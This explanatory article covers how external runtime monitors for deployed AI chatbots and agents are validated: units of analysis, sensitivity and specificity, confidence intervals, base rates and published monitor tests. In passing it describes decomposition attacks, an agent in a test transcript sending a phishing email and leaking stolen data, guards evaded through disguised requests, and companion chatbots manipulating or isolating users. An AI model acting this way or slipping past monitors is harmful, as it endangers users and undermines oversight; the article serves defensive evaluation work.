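# Validating external runtime monitors for deployed AI systems, and detecting harm that accumulates across sessions

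## What is an external runtime monitor, and what does it mean to validate one?

An external runtime monitor is a separate program that reads what a deployed AI system and its users write, and raises an alarm when it classifies the exchange as harmful. "Runtime" means that it works on live traffic. Most of the monitored systems run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some are chatbots, and others are agents, which run the model in a loop and let it call tools, such as an email client or a web browser, between steps. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls that training brittle and treats the monitor as a second layer of defence.

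Validating a monitor means measuring how often it raises an alarm when it should, and how often it stays quiet when it should, on cases whose true status someone has established independently. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) described validated methods and even a common terminology as nascent in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They define monitoring much more broadly than external runtime monitoring, as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial operation, so a count of server outages would qualify.

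Suppose a university runs a support chatbot for students who feel low or anxious. A second program, the monitor, receives a copy of the text of each conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 for how likely it is that something harmful has happened. If the score is 7 or higher, the monitor alerts a duty counsellor. The monitor works only from this text and has no access to the inner workings of the chatbot's model.

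The university is invented, but Ash, a mental-health chatbot with real users, has a similar arrangement. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an independent classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that checks the user's messages for signs of suicide or self-injury. It has no access to the chatbot's internal state or replies. When the classifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and Ash enters a more closely monitored mode for up to five turns. Because the classifier sees only the user's messages, it can detect a user in danger but not a bad reply from the chatbot.

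### What a monitor reads and when it acts

Some monitors use more than text. An LLM computes long lists of numbers, called its internal states, as it produces each word, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to recognise harmful continuations from them. Probes need little extra computation because the LLM has already produced these numbers. *AERIC* (2026) presents such a monitor, with 387 trainable parameters in its scoring parts. On 63 harmful prompts, it increased the average response time by 2.34%, compared with 79.40% for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate guard model that checks text as it appears. But a company that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't access its internal states. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, therefore presents detectors that need only the text of the replies.

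Large developers combine the two. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade, a two-stage monitor in which a probe checks cases first and passes some to a prompted language model, which takes more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that also starts with a probe and then combines a probe with an external text classifier. The accuracy of such a hybrid does not show how accurate the text classifier would be by itself.

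Monitors also differ in when they act. A blocking monitor must finish its check before the reply appears or the agent's action takes effect, while a reviewing monitor checks the logs afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool that does both. It blocks unsafe images and video in real time, but in some settings it runs in the background so that the user does not have to wait. Another OpenAI monitor only reviews. According to IT Brief UK, it checks the sessions of the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of their end and sends suspicious cases to people. A monitor can also guide a chatbot without blocking anything. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), a classifier assesses each user message, and the chatbot receives the assessment as guidance for its next reply.

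Timing matters for validation because a live monitor has less to read than one that reviews finished transcripts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compared automated judges that checked a model's reasoning for errors step by step with judges that saw the finished trace. The step-by-step judges missed 42.2% of errors, and the judges that saw the finished trace missed 38.3%. According to the paper, this gap is not a calibrated estimate of how much live operation reduces detection. Still, sensitivity measured on complete transcripts probably overstates the sensitivity of a monitor that must act halfway through them.

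### Message, exchange, session, history

Every validation has a unit of analysis, the item that receives one label and one verdict. The unit can be a single message, an exchange (a user's message and the reply), a session (one conversation or agent run from start to finish), or a user's history (all of their sessions in order).

Judging exchanges together rather than separately can reverse the verdict on whether they are harmful. Suppose a student asks the university's chatbot whether one missed dose of her antidepressant matters, and it correctly answers that a single missed dose is rarely an emergency. She complains of side effects, and it responds with sympathy. She says she is taking a break from whatever makes her foggy, and it tells her that listening to her body is sensible. She says she feels clearer this week, and it encourages her to keep doing what works. A counsellor who saw only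 one of these exchanges would probably let it pass. Together, they show a chatbot encouraging someone who has abruptly stopped a prescribed medicine, without once suggesting that she call her doctor. If the same exchanges were spread over four evenings, each session would look harmless too, and only the history across sessions would show the harm. Cumulative harm is harm that results from a series of messages or sessions, none of which need be harmful alone.

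Misuse of agents has the same structure, except that it is deliberate. In a decomposition attack, as Pramod and colleagues define it, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that together achieve it, although none does so alone. They add that the timing of a flag matters. In one of their transcripts, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and emails out the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be groundless and a flag at message 71 would be too late to stop anything, yet a test with one label per session counts both as successes. They therefore count early, timely and late flags separately.

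A monitor can read more text than it judges. The classifier in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* judges one user message at a time but reads the whole preceding conversation. Extra context often helps. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped lines of chat from the gaming platform in fifties, because the same line can be innocent in one conversation and part of grooming in another. Cunningham and colleagues replaced a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies, with a single classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt. Paid attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the single classifier, which is about half the rate. The second rate rests on only two vulnerabilities, and the two setups guarded different models, though the team doubts that the difference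 in models mattered much.

Scoring longer stretches of conversation is not always better. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored the same mental-health conversations turn by turn and as wholes, and the averages tracked each other closely. Averages can agree even when the scores for individual conversations like the student's differ, and the paper acknowledges that its turn scores do not show how earlier context changes the meaning of a turn. In long transcripts, one alarming sentence can get lost among hundreds of ordinary ones, a problem that *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) compares to finding a needle in a haystack.

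### Scoring verdicts against labels

Suppose counsellors at the university read 1,000 sessions without seeing the monitor's results and judge 100 sessions harmful. The monitor has flagged 125 of the same 1,000. Comparing the two sets of results gives four counts.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

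Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless sessions that it does not flag, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. The remaining 5% is the false-positive rate. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Precision affects the duty counsellor most directly, because it determines what share of her alerts are worth the interruption.

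Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column of the table, but positive predictive value uses both, so it falls when harm becomes rarer even if the monitor has not changed. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of the three. This monitor classifies 935 of 1,000 sessions correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 900 correctly.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold, the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the university lowers the threshold from 7 to 5, and the monitor flags 92 of the harmful sessions and 180 of the harmless ones. Sensitivity rises to 92%, specificity drops to 80%, and only about a third of the alerts are genuine. A sensitivity figure therefore means very little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since a monitor that flags every session has 100% sensitivity.

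Published tests use different rules to set the threshold. Pramod and colleagues report the best recall they can get while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts, reasoning that an operator can handle only a limited number of false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Akpinar and colleagues instead set the first stage of their cascade to the highest threshold that still catches at least 90% of the positives, and use the second stage to filter out false alarms. Differences between the headline sensitivities of these three systems therefore reflect the choice of threshold as much as the detectors themselves.

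The labels in the table's columns are the reference standard, which in the example is the counsellors' judgements. They stand in for the truth, so a validation can establish only how well the monitor agrees with them. If the counsellors overlook the danger in the antidepressant conversation and the monitor flags it, the flag counts as a false positive.

The measured sensitivity also depends on which sessions the counsellors happened to read. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. If the monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful sessions, the standard exact method gives a range of roughly 71% to 87%. If it catches 8 of 10, the measured sensitivity is still 80%, but the range is 44% to 97%. Even 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true sensitivity of 69%. Adding sessions to the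 test narrows this interval only if they are harmful ones. The interval also doesn't account for wrong labels or for test conversations that differ from what real users write.

### Why put the monitor outside the model?

Szoke and colleagues, who built an external monitor named ASTRA for therapy conversations, make the fullest case for keeping the monitor separate from the model. Users can get a model to ignore its safety training with adversarial prompts (jailbreaking), but an independent system won't necessarily fail at the same time. Szoke and colleagues also argue that strict filters inside a therapeutic chatbot make it less helpful. A person with depression who voices hopelessness may want to explore the thought, but a heavily filtered model gives them a list of crisis resources and ends the discussion. If a separate monitor is watching, the main model can continue the conversation.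 Operators can also change a separate monitor without changing the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, reads its safety policy each time it classifies something, so an operator can rewrite the policy without retraining anything.

However, external monitors vary in how independent they are. Anthropic's external classifier in the test above was a fine-tuned Claude model that monitored another Claude model. The two may well share some blind spots, and the same company runs both.

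External monitors can lack the context needed to recognize harm. Akpinar and colleagues point out that whether a chatbot's affectionate language harms someone depends on that person's circumstances, which the monitoring system doesn't know. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) argues that external guards rely mainly on surface cues in the text and may therefore miss harm that involves no openly toxic words. Monitors can also slow responses. In the measurements from *AERIC*, the guard models ShieldGemma and WildGuard, which had to reread the reply repeatedly as it grew, lengthened response times by 159% and 217%. Reviewing logs afterwards avoids this delay but is too late to prevent anything.

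Monitoring also adds to computing costs. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had added monitoring to all tool-using external traffic of its model GPT-6 Astra, at significant cost. Anthropic's first production classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of live traffic, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Their newer system flags 0.05% and costs far less, but it achieves this partly by reading the model's internal states, which a purely external monitor cannot do.

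A monitor also introduces errors of its own. Each false alarm interrupts a harmless conversation or takes up a reviewer's time, and an operator who trusts a weak monitor may drop other precautions.

### Testing the monitor is not testing the model

Many published safety tests look like monitor validations but measure how often a chatbot behaves badly, not how often a monitor would detect it. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) labels replies from the companion chatbot Replika as harmful or not. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) rates chatbots' replies and deliberately leaves out the conversation history so that each reply is judged on its own. Neither paper measures a monitor's detection rate. If a chatbot behaves well, a useless monitor can go unnoticed until the chatbot's behavior changes.

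Testing the chatbot and the monitor together does not settle whether the monitor works either. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the guard's share of refusals in systems where a guard stands in front of a model. When the guard blocks a request, a fixed message replaces the model's answer, so the guard's refusals are easy to count separately from the model's. With the same guard, models and harmful requests, the guard's share was 0% when the requests came through a channel it could not read, 41% to 45% when it read disguised requests as an attacker would send them, and 99% when the evaluators gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no guard in real use would see. In one comparison, a system whose guard produced 99 refusals refused all 100 harmful requests, and a system whose guard produced none still refused 91. A system's safety is therefore weak evidence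 that its monitor works, and even a direct test of the monitor is misleading if it uses inputs the monitor would not receive in deployment.

Monitor validation can borrow a method from chatbot evaluation. VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Its scorer is an LLM judge, a language model that labels text according to a written definition. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked that judge before relying on it. Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. Validating a monitor needs the same comparison. But this judge rated finished conversations of at most 20 turns between a chatbot and a simulated user, while a monitor on live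 traffic has to work on longer, messier conversations, often before they end.

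## How accurate are monitors on conversations written to test them?

Most published tests of mental-health monitors use invented conversations, and they report sensitivities from 59% to 100%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in the test material, because an explicit statement of suicidal intent is far easier to detect than a chatbot's reply that should have been more careful.

### ASTRA: whole therapy conversations

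ASTRA, a monitor built by Szoke and colleagues at Rush University Medical Center, consists of a prompt and a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Three licensed clinicians wrote the prompt, which describes the task and defines eight kinds of risky behaviour. A program sends the prompt and a complete transcript to the model, which answers yes or no for each category. Four categories concern the user: thoughts of self-harm, thoughts of harming others, flirting with the chatbot, and using it for something other than therapy. The other four concern the chatbot: a poor response to self-harm, a poor response to thoughts of harming others, flirting, and rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks.

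For the test, published in *JMIR Mental Health* in May 2026, three licensed clinicians wrote 100 transcripts of a user talking to an AI therapist. They received the titles of the eight categories without definitions. They were told to write roughly equal numbers of short transcripts (15 to 30 turns) and long ones (31 to 60). Half of the risky behaviour was to be subtle, such as a user calling life pointless, and half overt, such as a user describing a specific plan for suicide. Some transcripts were to contain no risky behaviour. A clinician and a research assistant independently coded every transcript, and a third rater settled the 49 of 800 ratings where they disagreed.

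| Behaviour | Flagged / present | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: self-harm | 21 / 21 | 1.00 (0.84–1.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| User: harm to others | 16 / 17 | 0.94 (0.71–1.00) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| User: flirting | 16 / 16 | 1.00 (0.79–1.00) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| User: misuse of the tool | 11 / 13 | 0.85 (0.55–0.98) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Chatbot: poor response to self-harm | 17 / 23 | 0.74 (0.54–0.90) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
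| Chatbot: poor response to harm to others | 14 / 15 | 0.93 (0.68–1.00) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Chatbot: flirting | 16 / 17 | 0.94 (0.71–1.00) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Chatbot: rude or inappropriate remarks | 17 / 25 | 0.68 (0.46–0.85) | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Szoke and colleagues published the rates for all 100 transcripts, and the counts in the second column are calculated from them. In total, ASTRA flagged 64 of 67 risky behaviours by users (96%) but only 64 of 80 by the chatbot (80%). It recognised every user who expressed thoughts of self-harm, yet missed about a quarter of the cases in which the chatbot handled such thoughts badly. The second task is probably harder because the monitor must notice the risk and then judge that the reply fell short, sometimes because of something the chatbot left out. For rude remarks, the paper suggests that the model may be insensitive to cultural nuance.

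The team revised the prompt after the first 50 transcripts and tested the new version on the other 50. Sensitivity to rude remarks was 0.79 with the first prompt (11 of 14) and 0.55 with the second (6 of 11). The revision extended a category unrelated to rudeness to cover poor responses to signs that someone was abusing or neglecting a minor. It may still have affected how the model judged rudeness, or the second batch of rude remarks may have been harder to spot. The drop could also be due to chance. If the true sensitivity had stayed the same, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 39% by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. Running both prompts on all 100 transcripts would have separated these explanations better. The team also ran the model only once per transcript, with a setting that makes its output partly random, so a second run might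 have changed some verdicts. Szoke and colleagues recommend that future studies run the model several times and use the majority verdict.

The human coders used ASTRA's own prompt as their guide, so a disagreement between them and ASTRA reflects a different reading of the transcript rather than a different definition of harm. But the coders also inherited the prompt's omissions. The first version did not cover harm to minors, an omission one coder noticed while working through the first 50 transcripts. If nobody had noticed, ASTRA and the coders could both have missed such cases, and the study would have counted that as agreement. The results therefore show that GPT-5-Chat applies this prompt much as trained people do, which is weaker than showing that it finds harm. Szoke and colleagues write that their findings are not evidence that ASTRA is ready for deployment.

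### How much does 21 out of 21 prove?

The 95% confidence interval for ASTRA's perfect score on user self-harm starts at 84%. It is an exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, calculated from the probabilities of each possible count rather than a bell-curve approximation. The lower limit is the true sensitivity at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring. The upper limit works the same way in the other direction.

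When a monitor misses nothing, the calculation is short. If its true sensitivity is *s* and the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is *s* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *s*ⁿ. Setting *s*ⁿ = 0.025 and solving for *s* gives the lower limit:

*s* = 0.025^(1/*n*)

For 21 cases, the lower confidence bound on sensitivity is 0.839. A monitor that misses about one self-harm case in six would still catch all 21 about once in 40 attempts. To reach a lower bound of *s* with no misses, a study needs *n* = ln 0.025 / ln *s* positive cases, rounded up. A single miss raises that number by about half.

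| Lower 95% limit to be shown | Positives needed with no misses | Positives needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 54 |
| 95% | 72 | 110 |
| 99% | 368 | 555 |

About one in five of the ASTRA transcripts contained user self-harm. At that rate, even if the monitor caught every case, clinicians would have to write roughly 340 transcripts to support a lower limit of 95% on its sensitivity, and about 1,750 to support 99%.

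The evidence for subgroups is even weaker. Szoke and colleagues say that roughly half of the self-harm cases were subtle, so the claim that ASTRA detects subtle cases rests on about 10 cases, too few to rule out a sensitivity as low as 69%. ASTRA detected 17 of 23 poor chatbot responses to self-harm. The published interval for that sensitivity is 54% to 90%, and an exact calculation puts the lower end at 52%, so ASTRA could be missing anywhere from a tenth to nearly half of these responses.

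The "exact" interval also accounts only for chance, and its calculation treats the 21 cases as independent draws even though three people wrote all of the transcripts. If each of them had a habitual way of depicting a suicidal user, the 21 cases vary less than 21 unrelated users would, and the interval should be wider.

### SHIELD: single replies from companion chatbots

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIELD, which supervises chatbots that people use for company or romance. Like ASTRA, SHIELD is a prompt given to an existing model, but it judges only the chatbot's conduct, which ASTRA was weaker at judging. It looks for emotional over-attachment, violations of consent and boundaries, role-play of abuse or crime, manipulation that prolongs the conversation, and encouragement to withdraw from other people.

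The team had language models write 100 user messages, 90 about these five problems and 10 asking ordinary technical questions. They sent each message to five chatbot models and obtained 498 usable exchanges, each with one message and one reply. The replies were real model output, whereas clinicians scripted both sides of the ASTRA transcripts. One senior author with experience as a psychotherapist labelled all the exchanges and judged 64 inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of the 64, a sensitivity of 59.4% (95% interval 47.1% to 70.5%). It also flagged 22 of 433 appropriate exchanges, which gives a specificity of 94.9%.

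The paper's abstract describes the result as a 50% to 79% reduction in concerning content. Those percentages are SHIELD's lowest and highest sensitivity across the five chatbots. It flagged 8 of 16 inappropriate replies by GPT-4.1 and 11 of 14 by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The percentages amount to a reduction only if every flag removes the harm, but SHIELD responds to a bad reply by showing the user a warning. More than half of the false alarms came from Gemma 3 1B's replies, so the specificity would be different with another mix of chatbots.

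SHIELD's sensitivity depended heavily on how fully its prompt described the five problems. It was 59.4%, the figure given above, with full definitions, 46.9% with short keyword descriptions, and 29.7% with only the problems' names. Sensitivity also fell to 45.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Llama Scout 4 as the underlying model, and Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained specifically to classify unsafe content, flagged nothing. The 59.4% is the best result among these combinations, all tested on the same exchanges, so it may slightly overstate SHIELD's sensitivity.

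These results don't show that ASTRA is the better monitor, because the two systems ran on different models and looked for different things, and SHIELD had much less to read. Over-attachment and social isolation develop over weeks, so a single reply often shows little of either. Ben-Zion and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, along with the reliance on one annotator. SHIELD's interval also has the same weakness as ASTRA's. The 498 exchanges are not independent tests, because they come from 100 messages, each of which appears up to five times with a different chatbot's reply.

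### Why accuracy above 90% can hide missed harm

The abstract of the ASTRA paper leads with accuracy above 0.90 in every category. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common harmful and harmless cases are in the test:

accuracy = sensitivity × share harmful + specificity × share harmless

Poor responses to self-harm appear in 23 of the 100 ASTRA transcripts. ASTRA detected 17 of them (74%) and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 94%, mostly because it correctly classified the 77 transcripts without a poor response.

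The problem is clearer with SHIELD, which classified 449 of 497 exchanges correctly (90%) but missed two in five inappropriate replies. Llama Guard 4, which detected none of them, would score 87% on the same material because 87% of the exchanges were appropriate. The accuracy of a partly useful supervisor and a useless one therefore differs by only three percentage points. If only 1 exchange in 100 were inappropriate and the error rates stayed the same, Llama Guard 4 would score higher than SHIELD, at 99% against about 95%.

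Across all eight categories, ASTRA had 19 misses and 8 false alarms. Szoke and colleagues suggest that a safety monitor should perhaps lean the other way, toward false alarms, as a smoke detector does. The paper found no significant imbalance when it tested each set of 50 transcripts separately, but it warns that a real imbalance could easily go undetected with so few errors. For poor responses to self-harm, the two sets together had 6 misses and no false alarms. If both kinds of error were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, because looking through eight categories raises the odds of finding such a split by chance.

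### Larger tests of crisis detection

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests a crisis filter on enough crisis messages to estimate its sensitivity precisely. The filter belongs to Verily, a health technology company that funded the study and employed most of the team. It is a prompted language model that classifies each user message separately as expressing a mental-health crisis or not. Language models generated the 1,800 test messages, half of which expressed crises of nine types, from suicide and psychosis to neglect. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 others, so its sensitivity was 99.0% (95% interval 98.1% to 99.5%) and its specificity 99.2%.

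The interval is narrow, but the test messages were easy to classify. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk directly, so a filter that recognised only direct statements could have reached 91% sensitivity. Only about 80 were ambiguous, such as one from a user who feels she is always walking on eggshells around someone. If all nine misses were among those 80, the filter's sensitivity to ambiguous messages would be 89%, which can't be seen from the overall figure. The harmless messages were also easy, since they were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet. The two clinicians who labelled the set agreed at 0.99 after correction for chance, whereas the two ASTRA coders had agreed at 0.78 on their first ten transcripts. The clinicians' near-perfect agreement is a reason to trust the labels, but it also suggests that few of the messages required expert judgement.

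Nelson and colleagues then tried the filter on 794 messages written by people, from a public NVIDIA dataset about suicide and self-harm. Sensitivity was nearly unchanged at 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%. The filter wrongly flagged about 1 in 7 harmless messages, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in the first set. One probable reason is that harmless messages in a dataset about suicide resemble real crises much more closely than a question about a lab result does.

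Two rival monitors, by contrast, caught a larger share of the crises in NVIDIA's set than in Verily's. OpenAI's general moderation model caught 41.9% in Verily's set and 88.2% in NVIDIA's. Some of Verily's crisis types, such as neglect, lay outside the categories OpenAI built the model to detect, but it also caught only 67.5% of Verily's suicide messages. NVIDIA's own guard model caught 75.9% in Verily's set and 90.7% in NVIDIA's, though Nelson and colleagues warn that NVIDIA had used messages from its set to train the model. The Verily filter was more than twice as sensitive as OpenAI's model on Verily's set, but the gap between them was only ten percentage points on NVIDIA's.

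*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* reports a large test of a monitor on whole conversations. Sword Health, a digital care company, had a language model play patients in conversations with two chatbots, using profiles that drew on real mental-health posts from Reddit. Five psychologists labelled 662 conversations, with at least three rating each one. Against their labels, the company's monitor had a sensitivity of 92% (88% to 95%) and a specificity of 85% (78% to 91%). It detected risk 1.9 turns later than the psychologists on average, although the typical delay was zero. Performance did not fall measurably in longer conversations. These results also call for caution because the test material was repetitive. The 662 conversations came from 200 profiles, and some pairs shared an identical opening.

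Sword Health's monitor was also tested on human-written prompts and single Reddit posts. Its sensitivity was 88% on both, slightly lower than on simulated conversations, but its specificity was higher, at 98% and 94%. The human-written material was not harder on every measure, though judging a single post is a different task from judging a whole conversation. All of these tests measure how well a monitor detects a user at risk, with sensitivities as high as 92% or 99% for crisis detection. They don't measure how often it would notice a chatbot responding badly, which is where ASTRA and SHIELD did worst.

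### What invented conversations can and cannot test

Invented conversations let researchers test a monitor on harms that are too rare or too private to collect. Szoke and colleagues chose them because real transcripts are confidential and risky behaviour is uncommon, so finding enough cases would require people to read very large numbers of private conversations. Researchers can also ask for subtle cases, vary the length, or produce many examples of a neglected harm. The Sword Health team, for instance, rewrote posts from the perspective of someone who intends to hurt another person, a danger that earlier work on risk detection had largely ignored. Researchers can also run several monitors, or several versions of one prompt, on the same conversations without exposing anyone to a failure. Ben-Zion and colleagues used such a test to discover that Llama Guard 4 was useless for their purpose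 before anybody relied on it.

Test conversations themselves need checking. In *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, generated test conversations and psychiatrists verified them. The model did well with neutral material but made frequent errors with suicidal thoughts and therapy-like exchanges, which are the cases such a test is meant to cover. Clinicians who write transcripts avoid some of these errors, but they can include only the dangers they think of. The ASTRA writers worked from eight category titles, so their transcripts provide little evidence of whether the monitor would detect a kind of harm outside those categories.

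Generated text also differs from what real users write. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open safety classifier, describes generated prompts as grammatically uniform, overly explicit and unlike real traffic in style. A classifier trained on them may learn to recognise their style instead of the harm. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language models did well as moderators on generated benchmarks but poorly on real Twitter posts. Llama Guard, an earlier model in the same Meta family, did very well on generated examples of hatred toward immigrants but labelled a real, openly hostile tweet about them as safe.

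The size of this gap varies between monitors, so researchers can't correct for it by discounting all synthetic scores by a fixed amount. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) measured how often a monitor gives a harmful session a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard both scored close to 1.0 on generated sessions. On sessions that people had written, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. An operator could not have used their near-identical synthetic scores to choose between them.

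Tests with invented material can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Beyond Simulations*, the chatbot Ash failed far more often on published suicide and self-injury prompts than in conversations with its users. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team ran the test prompts on Ash's model without its separate classifier, but researchers also often write test prompts to be harder than ordinary use. A failure on invented material is therefore a reason for an operator to investigate, and it can be enough to reject a monitor that misses plain statements of harm. Passing is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how well the monitor handles the way the operator's users write.

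These tests also can't show how often harm occurs, because their makers decide how much of it to include. Half of Verily's messages were crises, and the psychologists found risk in 75% of Sword Health's conversations. Inappropriate replies made up 13% of the SHIELD exchanges, but most of the messages that prompted them concerned the problems SHIELD was built to find. Such cases usually make up a far smaller share of ordinary traffic, so an operator has to recalculate the positive predictive value for the real base rate before deciding how many alerts a counsellor could trust.

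## Why can an accurate monitor still raise mostly false alarms?

Almost all real sessions are harmless, so a monitor that is wrong about only a few percent of them can still raise far more false alarms than true ones. Ben-Zion and colleagues published the numbers needed to calculate this effect for SHIELD, the prompt-based supervisor for companion chatbots. SHIELD flagged 59.4% of inappropriate exchanges and 5.1% of appropriate ones, and 63.3% of its alarms were correct (its positive predictive value). That value depends partly on how common inappropriate exchanges are, and they made up 12.9% of the test set.

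### Counting alarms in 100,000 sessions

Suppose a monitor with SHIELD's error rates checks 100,000 sessions of the university's chatbot, and 1% of them are harmful. The monitor flags 594 of the 1,000 harmful sessions and 5,030 of the 99,000 harmless ones. The duty counsellor receives 5,624 alerts, of which 10.6% are genuine. SHIELD classified single exchanges, so its error rates on whole sessions could differ.

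| Base rate | Harmful sessions | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 12,900 | 7,659 | 4,425 | 63% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 594 | 5,030 | 11% |
| 0.15% | 150 | 89 | 5,073 | 1.7% |

As harm becomes rarer, true alarms fall in proportion, but false alarms hardly change because nearly all the traffic was already harmless.

Bayes' rule turns this count into a formula. Let π be the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The probability that a session is harmful and flagged is π × Se, and the probability that it is harmless and flagged is (1 − π) × (1 − Sp). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

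PPV = π × Se / [π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)]

An equivalent version uses odds, the probability that a session is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × Se / (1 − Sp)

For SHIELD, the multiplier Se / (1 − Sp) is about 12, so an alarm raises the odds that a session is harmful about twelvefold at any base rate. But if 0.15% of sessions are harmful, the probability that a flagged session is harmful is still only 1.7%.

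For half of the alarms to be true, the two terms in the formula's denominator must be equal, which requires a specificity of 1 − π × Se / (1 − π). At a base rate of 0.15% and a sensitivity of 90%, the required specificity is 99.86%, or one false alarm in about 740 harmless sessions. When harm is this rare, the value of an alert depends almost entirely on specificity, and raising the sensitivity to 100% lowers the required specificity only to 99.85%.

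Few published tests are large enough to confirm a specificity of 99.86%. Even a monitor that raised no false alarms would have to be tested on about 2,700 harmless sessions before the lower end of its 95% confidence interval reached that figure. SHIELD was tested on 433 appropriate exchanges, and the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from 92.4% to 96.6%. At a 1% base rate, with sensitivity held fixed, its positive predictive value would be 7% at the low end of that interval and 15% at the high end.

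All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate falls, and they may not. Nine in ten of the messages in SHIELD's test concerned the problems it looks for, so many of the appropriate exchanges were probably hard to tell from inappropriate ones. Everyday traffic contains far more recipes and homework, and SHIELD might raise fewer false alarms there. Verily's crisis filter had a specificity of 99.2% on everyday harmless messages, but 85.9% on harmless messages from a dataset about suicide. At a base rate of 0.15%, its predictive value would be about 16% with the first specificity and 1% with the second. A predictive value recomputed from a benchmark is therefore hypothetical, and an operator needs to measure specificity on its own harmless traffic.

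### How common is the harm?

Published base rates for suicide risk among chatbot users differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The high end comes from *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), which recruited adults online to try Sona, a mental-health chatbot. All participants answered a standard depression questionnaire, which includes an item on how often in the past two weeks they had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer other than "not at all" counted as a positive screen. The low end comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how often signs of a crisis appear in ordinary ChatGPT use.

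| Population | Unit | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults trying Sona | Person | Any such thoughts in the past two weeks | 13% (81 of 624) |
| Adults trying Sona, with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety | Person | Any such thoughts in the past two weeks | 20.5% (133 of 650) |
| ChatGPT users | User active in a given week | Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
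| ChatGPT users | User active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT traffic | Message | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |
| ChatGPT traffic | Message | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% |

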